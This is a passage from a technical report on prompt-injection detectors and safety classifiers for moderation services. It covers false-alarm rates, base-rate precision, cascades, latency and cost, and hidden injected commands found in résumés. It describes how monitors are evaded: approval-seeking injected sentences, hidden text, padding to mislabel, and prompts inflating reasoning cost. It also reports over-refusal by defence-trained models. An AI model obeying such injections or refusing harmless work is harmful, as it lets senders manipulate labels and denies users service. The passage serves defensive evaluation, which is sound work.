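| Violates the policy | A scam that tells the reviewer to approve it | The same scam without that sentence |
| Allowed by the policy | An honest advertisement that tells the reviewer to approve it | A security newsletter that quotes such a sentence as a warning |

A perfect detector would flag both texts in the first column, and a perfect classifier would label the two rows differently. The newsletter's author is not trying to sway the model, so the newsletter contains no injection and flagging it is a false alarm. A weak classifier might still follow the quoted sentence.

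### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose N texts arrive and a share π of them, the base rate, contain prompt injection. If the detector's recall is r, it catches a share r of the injections, which gives rπN correct flags. If its false-alarm rate is f, it also flags f(1 − π)N of the other texts. Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, and N cancels out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

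The table applies this to 100,000 texts and a detector with r = 0.90 and f = 0.02.

| Base rate | Texts with injection | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

Many benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, as in the first row. At a service that receives one injection per thousand messages, 24 of every 25 flags from the same detector would be wrong.

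If 1% of texts contain injections, halving the false-alarm rate would raise precision from 31% to 48%, while catching every injection would raise it only to 34%. If 0.1% contain injections, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean text in 1,100 for half of its flags to be correct.

Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a Microsoft contest in which participants attacked an email assistant. Only 0.8% of first-phase submissions fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would have been more than 99% accurate without identifying a single successful attack.

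Researchers often report F1 instead, which combines precision P and recall r:

F1 = 2Pr / (P + r)

F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does. The detector in the table has an F1 of 0.94 on the evenly split collection, 0.46 at a base rate of 1% and 0.08 at 0.1%. An operator therefore needs r and f separately, plus an estimate of π from the service's own traffic.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

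NotInject is a collection of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in injections, such as "ignore". It has 113 prompts with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used it to compare eight families of safety models. These models detect unsafe text in general rather than injections specifically, but because the prompts are harmless, any flag is still an error.

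| Model | Flagged with one trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite's errors rose from two prompts to 12, which is unlikely to be chance. Most of the other differences amount to a few prompts.

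NotInject contains no attacks, so a model that hardly ever flags anything would also score zero on it. On six other safety tests, the three sizes of ShieldGemma had average F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.75, compared with 0.85 for LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model. ShieldGemma's zero may therefore partly reflect a tendency not to flag text. LLaDA-Guard's zero is more impressive, but NotInject doesn't test whether either model would catch an attack.

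Dedicated injection detectors did much worse in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words, then on the same prompts without those words.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary texts | With three trigger words | After removing the trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
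| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing trigger words cut ProtectAI's false alarms by 30 percentage points, so those words caused many of its errors. The last three detectors still made most of their errors after the words were removed, so trigger words cannot explain the errors that remained. Deepset flagged most harmless text of any kind.

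Prompted language models can avoid these false alarms, but sometimes only by missing attacks. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tested three small models on NotInject and on 5,000 attacks from the Microsoft email contest. Gemma 3 12B caught 95.7% of the attacks but flagged 41.5% of the harmless prompts. Phi-4-mini flagged only 0.9% of the harmless prompts but caught just 17.4% of the attacks. Llama 3.3 8B caught 59.8% of the attacks and flagged 9.4% of the harmless prompts.

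Wu and Maslowski then had one copy of each model argue that a text was an injection, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide. This reduced Gemma's false alarm rate to 26.4% but also reduced the share of attacks it caught to 73.8%. Only Phi-4-mini improved overall, catching 25.6% of attacks with no additional false alarms.

Flagging a text when any one of several detectors flags it can catch more attacks, but the results also include every detector's false alarms. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one detector to a set of rules raised the number of false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13.

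### Surface cues in models trained to resist injection

Li and colleagues found similar errors in models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. Like separate detectors, these models learn from examples of attacks and may learn to rely on the wrong cue.

In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated, harmless questions. On a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ training, it refused only 4% of the second questions. Mistral trained with SecAlign also refused about 90% of the second questions. In many training examples the injected instruction comes near the end, so a model can reduce its training errors by treating whatever comes late as an injection.

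Li and colleagues also report accuracy losses of up to 40% on reasoning tests, which they attribute to topics missing from the defence training. The evidence for this is weak. In the comparison meant to show it, the largest fall in average accuracy was from 31.6% to 12.8%, and nearly all the averages match those from the two-question test. Position may therefore account for much of the loss.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the test. In Li and colleagues' experiments, StruQ models refused 12% to 15% of prompts with three trigger words. A StruQ model in *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts with trigger words, including software documentation that explained how to ignore differences in spacing. A moderation model that refused such texts would leave many ordinary messages unlabelled.

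### Why results do not carry over to other text

A cybersecurity forum will receive far more suspicious-looking text than a shoe shop. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless security prompts drawn from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its usual test data flagged about a third of these prompts. With a false-alarm rate f of one third, recall r of 0.90 and a base rate of 1%, only about 3% of flags would be correct. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke errors, so the one-third rate is a warning for security forums, not an estimate of the false-alarm rate of a typical service.

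Shire and Kim trained three kinds of detector and tried every threshold, but none combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. Even at the most favourable settings, false-alarm rates averaged 23% to 28%. Adding harmless prompts that resemble injections to the training data almost eliminated errors on prompts written for the benchmark, but left many on the public ones. The detectors apparently learned to recognise the style of the added examples. Training on harmless texts from the same public sources might have worked better, but the researchers did not try this.

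Liu found that recall transfers just as poorly. Liu replayed the correct sequence of actions for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The resulting records were certain to be harmless because no language model took part and nobody had added an attack. Liu then inserted injections into copies of the tasks. The table shows each detector's false alarms at its usual threshold, then the share of injections it caught at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.

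| Detector | False alarms: AgentDojo | False alarms: τ-bench | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard had an excellent result on BIPIA but caught almost none of the injections in AgentDojo. False alarms were often on text with no suspicious words. For example, PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a short record confirming a password change. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's records, so the format of the text must have contributed to its errors. A detector's false-alarm ranking on one set of records predicted its ranking on the other fairly well, with exceptions such as Prismor.

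Training data explains much of the difference in recall. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short, standalone prompts. Inside τ-bench's records, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training set and 55.8% of those that were not. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect the same words within a longer record. Horizon-Labs's training set shared no data with the benchmarks, but it contained records similar to those that assistants read.

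These figures are also upper limits, because Liu's attacks did not adapt to the detectors. The attacks in all three benchmarks were instructions, so the recall figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors catch false pretexts. False pretexts succeeded most often in Koide and colleagues' phishing tests, and they may contain no command to detect.

### Decision models with no observed false alarms

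Some newer models avoid false alarms on suspicious words, at least in a small test. Delaunay (2026) audited five decision models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* The test had 125 attacks from an online game and 125 harmless questions, 50 of which contained words such as "override" or "password".

| Model | Parameters | Attacks caught | False alarms (of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|
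| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 9.6% | 1 |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 70.4% | 0 |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 69.6% | 0 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 80.0% | 0 |
| Clef-27B | 27 billion | 95.2% | 0 |

This is good evidence that a detector need not react to individual words. The result also differs from the trade-off that Wu and Maslowski found, because Clef-27B caught nearly every attack without raising a false alarm. The smaller models ranked the texts better than one would expect from their recall. Tev1-4B would score a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 99.6% of the time. Its threshold of 0.5 was too high for many of the attacks, and a lower one might catch more of them with few extra false alarms.

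Zero errors in 125 trials does not mean a false-alarm rate of zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Delaunay's upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 2.5%:

f = 1 − 0.025^(1/125) ≈ 2.9%

For a service that checks a million harmless messages a day, that bound allows up to 29,000 daily false alarms. With Clef-27B's recall and a base rate of 0.1%, the test results are consistent with any precision from 3% to 100%. For the 50 questions with suspicious words, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 7% on the false alarm rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need to test about 3,700 harmless texts without a false alarm.

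Those texts would also have to resemble the service's own. Delaunay's texts were 8 to 45 words long, and each attack stood alone rather than inside a longer message. PIGuard's results on τ-bench suggest that embedding an attack in a longer message could matter a great deal.

### Four responses to a flag

At a base rate of 1%, the detector in the precision example flags 2,880 of every 100,000 texts, and 1,980 of those flags are false alarms. The harm from the false alarms depends on what the service does with flagged texts.

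Rejecting every flagged text keeps 900 of the 1,000 injections away from the classifier. It also blocks the 1,980 other flagged texts, most of which may be harmless. Shire and Kim point out that a blocked text never reaches the model, so no later step can correct a wrongful block. The damage grows when one flag stops a whole series of steps. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless records in AgentDojo, but it raised at least one flag in 59.8% of the tasks. A service that rejects flagged messages in a long email conversation could similarly lose the whole conversation.

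A detector's score for a whole text does not show which words to delete, so it is not enough for removing only the suspicious passage. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 safety models on judging whether text was unsafe and on identifying the words that justified the judgement. The best F1 for judging prompts was 91%, but the best score for identifying the words, which measures overlap with the correct passage, was below 15% for prompts, reasoning and answers alike. Delaunay had more success with a method that removes one word at a time and records how much the score changes, but only about a third of the words it ranked highest were among the attack words he had marked. Tools that label every token, such as CommandSans, suit this task better than an ordinary detector.

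Automatic rewriting is also risky in moderation. Lek and colleagues used LLaDA-Guard to find and replace the words that made a prompt unsafe. It changed a request for the best ways to end the world into one for the best ways to understand the universe. This may be a success for an assistant, but a moderation service would then approve a message that its author never wrote.

Sending flagged texts to human reviewers preserves the evidence and gives each text a reliable label. At two minutes per text, 2,880 flags take 96 hours to review. If injections became ten times rarer, there would still be 2,088 flags, which would take about 70 hours, and one in every 23 flagged texts would be an injection. Reviewers also need to see the text the software extracted, because the ordinary view of a message may omit hidden text. The operator can use their decisions to measure precision on each customer's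 traffic, but needs a separate sample of unflagged texts to estimate how many injections the detector misses.

The service can instead pass the flag to the classifier along with the complete text. An ideal classifier would not need the flag, but a real model may benefit from the reminder. The weight it should give the flag depends on the base rate of injections. Suppose that 90% of texts with an injection violate the policy, compared with 5% of other texts, and that the detector's errors are unrelated to the correct label. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the probability of a violation from about 6% to 32%. At 0.1%, the increase is only from 5% to 9%. Neither figure would justify labelling the text a violation because of the flag alone.

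A language model that receives only the word "flagged" isn't given these numbers and may give the flag too much weight, as Gemma 3 seems to have done with warnings about manipulation. An operator could state the detector's measured precision in the prompt, but none of these benchmarks tests whether classifiers use it well. The injection also remains in the prompt, so a model that follows it may approve the scam despite the flag.

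## Measurements of delay and computing cost

Most protections add some delay or computation, and how much they add depends on the speed of each check and the order in which the checks run. For example, if an operator passes a detector's flag to the classifier, the classifier cannot start until the detector has finished.

Engineers usually report delay as percentiles, because a few very slow texts can distort the mean. Half of all texts wait no longer than the median, and 99% wait no longer than the 99th percentile. Throughput is the number of texts a system processes per second. It can rise even while each text waits longer, because a graphics processor (GPU) works more efficiently on many texts at once. Throughput determines the cost per text:

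cost per text = price of the hardware per hour / texts processed per hour

If a GPU costs $2 an hour and labels 10 texts a second, or 36,000 an hour, labelling a million texts costs about $56.

### Checks in sequence and in parallel

Suppose a sanitiser takes 5 ms, an injection detector 15 ms and a classifier 300 ms. If they run one after another, each text waits 320 ms. The sanitiser has to finish before the classifier starts, because the classifier reads its output. The detector reads the original text, so it can run beside the other two, and the service then waits only for the slower branch:

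max(15, 5 + 300) = 305 ms

Running the detector in parallel saves 15 ms here, but the classifier then processes every text, including those the service will reject. The detector in the earlier example flagged 2,880 of every 100,000 texts, so a service that rejects flagged texts could avoid nearly 3% of its classifier calls by running that detector first. The detector has to run first if its flag goes into the classifier's prompt or decides which texts to sanitise.

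When checks run in sequence, their mean delays add up exactly, but their 99th percentiles usually don't, because a text that is slow in one check may be fast in the next. When checks run in parallel, each text waits for the slowest check, so the share of delayed texts can be larger than for any single check. If five checks each take more than 100 ms on 1% of texts, and their delays are independent, then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of texts wait more than 100 ms. The real share is probably lower, because the same long texts tend to slow down every check.

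### Delays in a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap check on every text and a costly check on the few that the cheap one singles out. Suppose the cheap check takes 15 ms, the costly check takes 1,500 ms, and 2% of texts need both. The mean delay is

15 + 0.02 × 1,500 = 45 ms

In this example, 98% of texts wait 15 ms and the other 2% wait 1,515 ms. The mean wait is 45 ms, although no text waits exactly that long. The median is 15 ms and the 99th percentile is 1,515 ms.

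| Share sent to the costly check | Mean | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.5 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| 2% | 45 ms | 15 ms | 1,515 ms |
| 10% | 165 ms | 15 ms | 1,515 ms |
| 60% | 915 ms | 1,515 ms | 1,515 ms |

An operator who promises a 99th-percentile delay below 100 ms can send at most 1% of texts to the slow check, unless the service delivers messages before the check finishes.

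The slow check also needs spare capacity. At 1,000 messages a second, 20 need the slow check each second, and since each check takes 1.5 seconds, about 30 are in progress at once. If the service can run 40 at once and a burst of suspicious-looking messages doubles the share needing the check from 2% to 4%, 40 messages arrive for it each second but only about 27 finish. After a minute, 800 are waiting, and a new one waits about 30 seconds for its check to begin. An attacker can therefore slow the service down just by triggering the fast check, without getting past the slow one.

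A cascade can also miss more violations than its second, more compute-intensive check would miss alone, because the second check receives only what the first one flags. If the first check flags 95% of violations and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Operators therefore set the first check to flag borderline inputs too.

### Why timings from different papers disagree

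*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports delays for the same model in two serving configurations. The model has 0.6 billion parameters and labels Russian and English text safe or unsafe with a single token. In a run that compared it with other models, its median delay was 14.3 ms and its 99th percentile was 37.6 ms. In a separate run on one Nvidia A100 GPU, the median was 32.75 ms and the 99th percentile was 75.95 ms. Both runs used vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and sent one request at a time, so neither includes queueing time. The slower run used a setting that turns off one of vLLM's usual speed-ups.

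HiveTraceGuard-Pro was the fastest of 15 models in the comparison run, 0.41 ms ahead of Shieldstral, but it would have ranked fourth with the slower figure.

Published delays for a model can differ widely. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that its safety model, which reasons before it answers, takes about 36 ms per query on one Nvidia H100. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 ms for GuardReasoner's eight-billion-parameter version. One likely reason is that the lower figure is the total time for a batch divided by the number of queries in it. Operators therefore can't rank models by comparing the delays reported in each model's own paper.

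Comparisons within one run are more useful. The table lists some of the models that Oblakov and colleagues timed together, and each model's errors on Russian requests in which the researchers had changed the spelling or characters.

| Model | Parameters | Median delay | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 14.3 ms | 13% | 13% |
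| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 14.7 ms | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 37.2 ms | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 96.9 ms | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 152.7 ms | 5% | 15% |
| OpenGuardrails | 15 billion | 63.2 ms | 3% | 40% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 77.4 ms | 8% | 41% |

PolyGuard was slower than a model 30 times its size, so parameter counts are a poor guide to delay. Delay also depends on how many tokens a model writes and the software that runs it. The researchers built this test set themselves and used it while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so it favours their model. The three Qwen3Guard models are easier to compare fairly. The middle-sized model cut false positives from the smallest model's 12% to 4% and took about 60 ms longer. The largest took another 56 ms and missed slightly fewer harmful requests, but did not reduce false positives further.

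### Accuracy, false alarms and delay together

In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) compared several small encoders with much larger language models at detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety rules. On the researchers' own benchmark, their encoder Raudra was 96.2% accurate with a mean delay of 39 ms. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 91.3% accurate and took 801 ms, though with a short prompt not tuned for accuracy.

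The ranking depends on how common attacks are. Raudra wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts and missed 8.7% of attacks, while GPT-4o wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 30%. Attacks made up 28% of the benchmark. If they made up 1% of 100,000 texts, Raudra would make about 1,970 errors and GPT-4o about 700.

An operator could combine the two in a cascade, with GPT-4o checking only what Raudra flags. At a base rate of 1%, Raudra would send about 2.8% of texts to GPT-4o, and the mean delay would be about 61 ms. If the two models' errors are independent, false alarms would drop from about 1,880 to 8. But the cascade would miss 36% of attacks, because it catches an attack only if both models flag it. Lowering Raudra's threshold could recover some of the attacks that Raudra misses, but none that GPT-4o misses.

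In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline in which any stage can block a prompt. One stage strips punctuation, numbers and common words, then classifies what remains with a simple statistical model. Only the detector reads the stripped version, so this drastic sanitisation removes no evidence from the text that the model behind it receives.

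The simple stage blocked 96.5% of attacks and 13% of harmless prompts. The paper's discussion cites the 96.5% as evidence that the stage rarely blocks harmless prompts, but its tables use "positive" to mean harmless, so the figure is the share of attacks blocked. Most services would not accept a pipeline that blocked 13% of ordinary messages outright, but a cascade could send those messages to a better check instead.

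The pipeline timings are hard to interpret. Three combinations of stages averaged 30, 47 and 450 seconds per prompt, and the paper does not name the hardware. The 450-second and 47-second combinations differ in several parts besides the simple stage, though Rao and colleagues present the drop as an advantage of that stage. In the closest comparison, adding the simple stage to a database of known attacks and a classifier raised the average from 30 to 47 seconds. A quick stage that blocks most attacks should have lowered the average, unless the later stages still ran on blocked prompts.

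Rao and colleagues also timed only attack prompts. A pipeline that stops as soon as one stage blocks a text can finish early on attacks, but it has to run every stage on harmless texts. A cascade releases most harmless texts after an initial check that takes little computing, which suits a service whose traffic is nearly all harmless.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The largest published deployments of cascades protect chatbots. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI classify conversations for harm, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. This task differs from labelling emails or posts under a customer's policy, but the costs have the same structure, because the service has to check every text and few are harmful.

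*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system of separate classifiers for requests and answers, trained on artificial examples based on written rules. The system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's web page on the system, the rise was not statistically significant.

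Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three successors. They paid people to attack each system and counted serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added compute (first design = 100%) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
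| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Reading the request and the answer together used 50% more computing but roughly halved refusals. The weaknesses found in the last three systems are too few to rank those systems reliably.

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If checking one conversation with the second classifier costs 1, the average cost of the cascade is

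0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so a second stage that used less compute would save little. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but the cascade was only part of the reason. An updated model and better software had already reduced it by a factor of three.

The last system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a small formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while processing the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe forwarded 5.5% of traffic, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the whole system's additional compute at about 1%.

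Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the older 0.38%, but these figures measure different things. The older figure is the rise in refusals among sampled conversations. The newer one is the share of real requests the system would have refused during a month when it only recorded its decisions. The original design's rate was 0.073% by the second measure, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the new design's rate of wrong refusals is at most 0.05%.

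A probe would save less computation in a moderation service than in a chatbot. A chatbot already has to process the conversation to answer it, so the probe's input requires no extra computation. In a moderation service, reading the text is part of the classification work, so a probe on the classifier can save the computation used to write out reasoning but not the computation used to read. Like ASIDE, a probe also requires access to the model's internals.

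### Google's probes and OpenAI's safety reasoning

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A cascade with two thresholds uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends inputs with scores in between to a language model.

Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error ranges overlap. The researchers also report beating Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. That probably refers to a setting that sends fewer requests to Flash, because sending 8% of requests, if they were of average length, would cost about 8% as much as sending every request.

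Their results on single classifiers show how much length matters. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly of harmless code.

| Classifier | False positives: ordinary coding prompts | False positives: harmless security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
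| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring passage | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging dilutes a short attack among thousands of harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that averages over only ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. Keeping the highest result gives a long text more chances to cause a false alarm, and some probes of this general kind flagged over 40% of long harmless prompts. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much computation. The preferred probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

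OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that reasons about a written policy. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute, which is equivalent to adding up to 19% to the compute used for everything else. Anthropic's first system added 23.7%. To reduce this compute, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews, and sets them to miss as little as possible. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background while the user sees the answer. A moderation service could do the same with posts it can remove later, but not with a label that triggers a payment.

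OpenAI has published neither a delay in milliseconds nor a rate of wrong refusals for gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company reports how accurate the model is when it applies several policies at once. The 120b version got every label right for 46.3% of texts, the 20b version for 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. Checking several policies in one call avoids rereading the text for each policy, but the report does not show whether separate calls would be more accurate.

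### The price of reasoning before the label

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning. On standard safety benchmarks, reasoning raised average F1 only from 0.832 to 0.841. On policies the model had not seen in training, F1 rose from 0.845 to 0.878, so reasoning may help a service more if its customers write their own rules. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the two policy benchmarks.

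With full reasoning, the model wrote an average of about 300 tokens before giving the label. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut that to about 15. The shorter version matched full reasoning on the standard benchmarks but gained only about a quarter as much on the unfamiliar policies.

Newer models are designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. They do the intermediate work in internal numerical states, an approach called latent reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares a model of this kind with the written-reasoning model used to train it. The two models' F1 scores on the same benchmark were almost equal, at 88.9% and 89.1%. The table gives timings on one H100 and costs based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

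| Reasoning | Texts processed together | Time until the labels are ready | Texts per second | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 1 | 9.4 s | 0.11 | $5,200 |
| Written | 50 | 27.9 s | 1.8 | $310 |
| Latent | 1 | 0.07 s | 14.2 | $39 |
| Latent | 50 | 1.2 s | 40.5 | $14 |

Islam and colleagues calculate the time per text for batches of 50 by dividing the batch's total time by 50, which gives 25 ms for latent reasoning. Each text still waits 1.2 seconds for its whole batch to finish. Large batches therefore suit overnight résumé scoring better than a chat service.

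Explanations reduce the time that the latent model saves. Its delay rose from 70 to 505 ms when it also listed the words that made a text unsafe, and reconstructing the full reasoning took 2.8 seconds. A service could request explanations only for labels that a customer disputes.

The two other latent models show smaller gains. RealGuard took 57 ms, compared with 792 ms for GuardReasoner in the same test, and its F1 was slightly higher. *LPG* (2026), which reads a policy supplied by the operator, ran about five times as fast as the strongest written-reasoning model in its comparison and was at least as accurate.

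### Long and distracting texts

The cost of labelling a text with a language model depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Suppose writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. A 1,000-token prompt with a one-token answer costs 1,005 units, and 300 tokens of reasoning raise that to about 2,500. For a 10,000-token prompt, the same reasoning adds only 15%, because reading accounts for most of the cost. Longer texts also use more memory, so a GPU can process fewer of them at once. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's peak memory rose from 1.9 GiB for 2,048 tokens to 4.3 GiB for 8,192.

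Sreedhar and colleagues note that reasoning models tend to repeat themselves and digress, which can also make their reasoning longer than the task needs. A text full of irrelevant claims gives such a model more to discuss, and some of the messages injected in the phishing experiments contained instructions to write extremely long answers. The sender can therefore increase the operator's costs without changing the label.

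A limit on output tokens caps this overhead, but a model that reaches the limit before giving a label leaves the text unlabelled. Limiting input is also risky. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's prompt begins with the policy and ends with the text to be labelled, so cutting off either end can remove something the model needs. Without an input limit, though, the model may mislabel very long text. In one trial, it labelled a harmful request safe after the researchers had padded the request with about 80,000 tokens of filler, roughly twice the length they had verified the model could process.

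## Observations from hiring, email and software services

Companies that classify real applications and emails keep records of what people send them. These records can show attempts (manipulated texts) and detections (attempts the company noticed). They seldom show successes (attempts that changed a label), because nobody knows what the label would have been without the manipulation.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

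The most detailed record comes from hireEZ, which sells recruiting software. Zhang and colleagues worked with the company to search two collections of résumés for text that software can extract but a recruiter cannot see. One came from hireEZ's applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and goes back to July 2019.

| | Applicant matching | Applicant tracking | Total |
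|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 | 196,682 |
| Flagged as containing a hidden injection | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) | 2,030 (1.03%) |
| Share of flagged résumés without a command | 90.5% | 95.7% | 93% |
| Flagged résumés with a command (approximate) | 94 | 45 | 139 |

Most of the hidden text was skills. Some applicants hid invented experience, a certificate or a word-for-word copy of the employer's job requirements. Only about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden command. At that base rate, the precision formula implies that an ordinary detector looking only for commands would be wrong nearly every time it flagged a résumé.

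About 60% of the commands combined several well-known techniques, and another 28% were as simple as "Hire Me". Zhang and colleagues found no text of the kind that automated search produces in laboratory attacks, but such text often looks like gibberish, so their detector may have discarded some of it as damage from file conversion. Still, the handwritten templates in many benchmarks seem closer than optimised attacks to the commands that a small share of applicants use.

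### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) begins with rules about how each piece of text looks on the page. It flags text that is extremely small, leaves almost no ink, barely varies in brightness or nearly matches its background. For the last of these, it treats each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and measures the distance between the text and its background:

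d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

Black text on white paper gives a distance of about 442. HCD flags anything below 15.

These rules also flag harmless text, such as decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks. GPT-5 therefore checks whether each flagged excerpt is an attempt to manipulate the screening. This costs little because only about 2% of résumés reach this step and the model is given only the excerpts.

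The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) gives GPT-5 pictures of all the pages along with the extracted text, and prompts it to list the extracted words that are missing from the pictures. This method needs no list of hiding techniques, so it might catch a new one. But GPT-5 can overlook words in a long résumé, or report that visible words are hidden.

Both detectors returned valid results for 62,029 of the applicant-matching résumés. The comparison excluded the remaining quarter, mostly because VDA timed out on unusually long documents. The researchers then checked some of the results by hand.

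| Detectors' result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real injections among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged by VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Flagged by neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Applying the rates from the samples to each whole group gives the precision of each detector:

HCD: (517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793 = 86.1%

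VDA: (517 + 41) / 602 = 92.7%

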